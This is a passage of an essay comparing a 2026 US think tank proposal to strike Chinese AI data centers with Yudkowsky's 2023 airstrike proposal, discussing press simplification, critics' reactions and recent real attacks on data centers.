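OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports wide criticism of the think tank's recommendation as reckless. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centers over how China might use them in the future "would be the height of recklessness." The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* that Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened missile attacks on the American mainland in return. titotal had warned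 about this kind of retaliation.

Stokes hedged his proposal, acknowledged the risk of war and asked mainly for planning, but headline writers still reduced it to bombing data centers within about two weeks of the report. More careful wording from Yudkowsky would therefore probably not have stopped people from shortening his proposal in the same way. Hostility to AI safety does not seem necessary for this either, since Stokes was writing about competition with China. People reduce a proposal to bomb another country's data centers to the bombing because that is the startling part.

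Stokes's critics said that he might start a war. Yudkowsky's critics said that too, but some also called his movement a cult and blamed its warnings for a firebombing. Those charges have more to do with his predictions of extinction, and the people who believe them, than with the airstrike proposal.

The passage of three and a half years weakens the comparison. Bombing a data center was a strange idea to most readers in March 2023. By September 2026, Iran had bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The following month, Ukrainian drones knocked out three of the Russian internet company Yandex's data centers in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.
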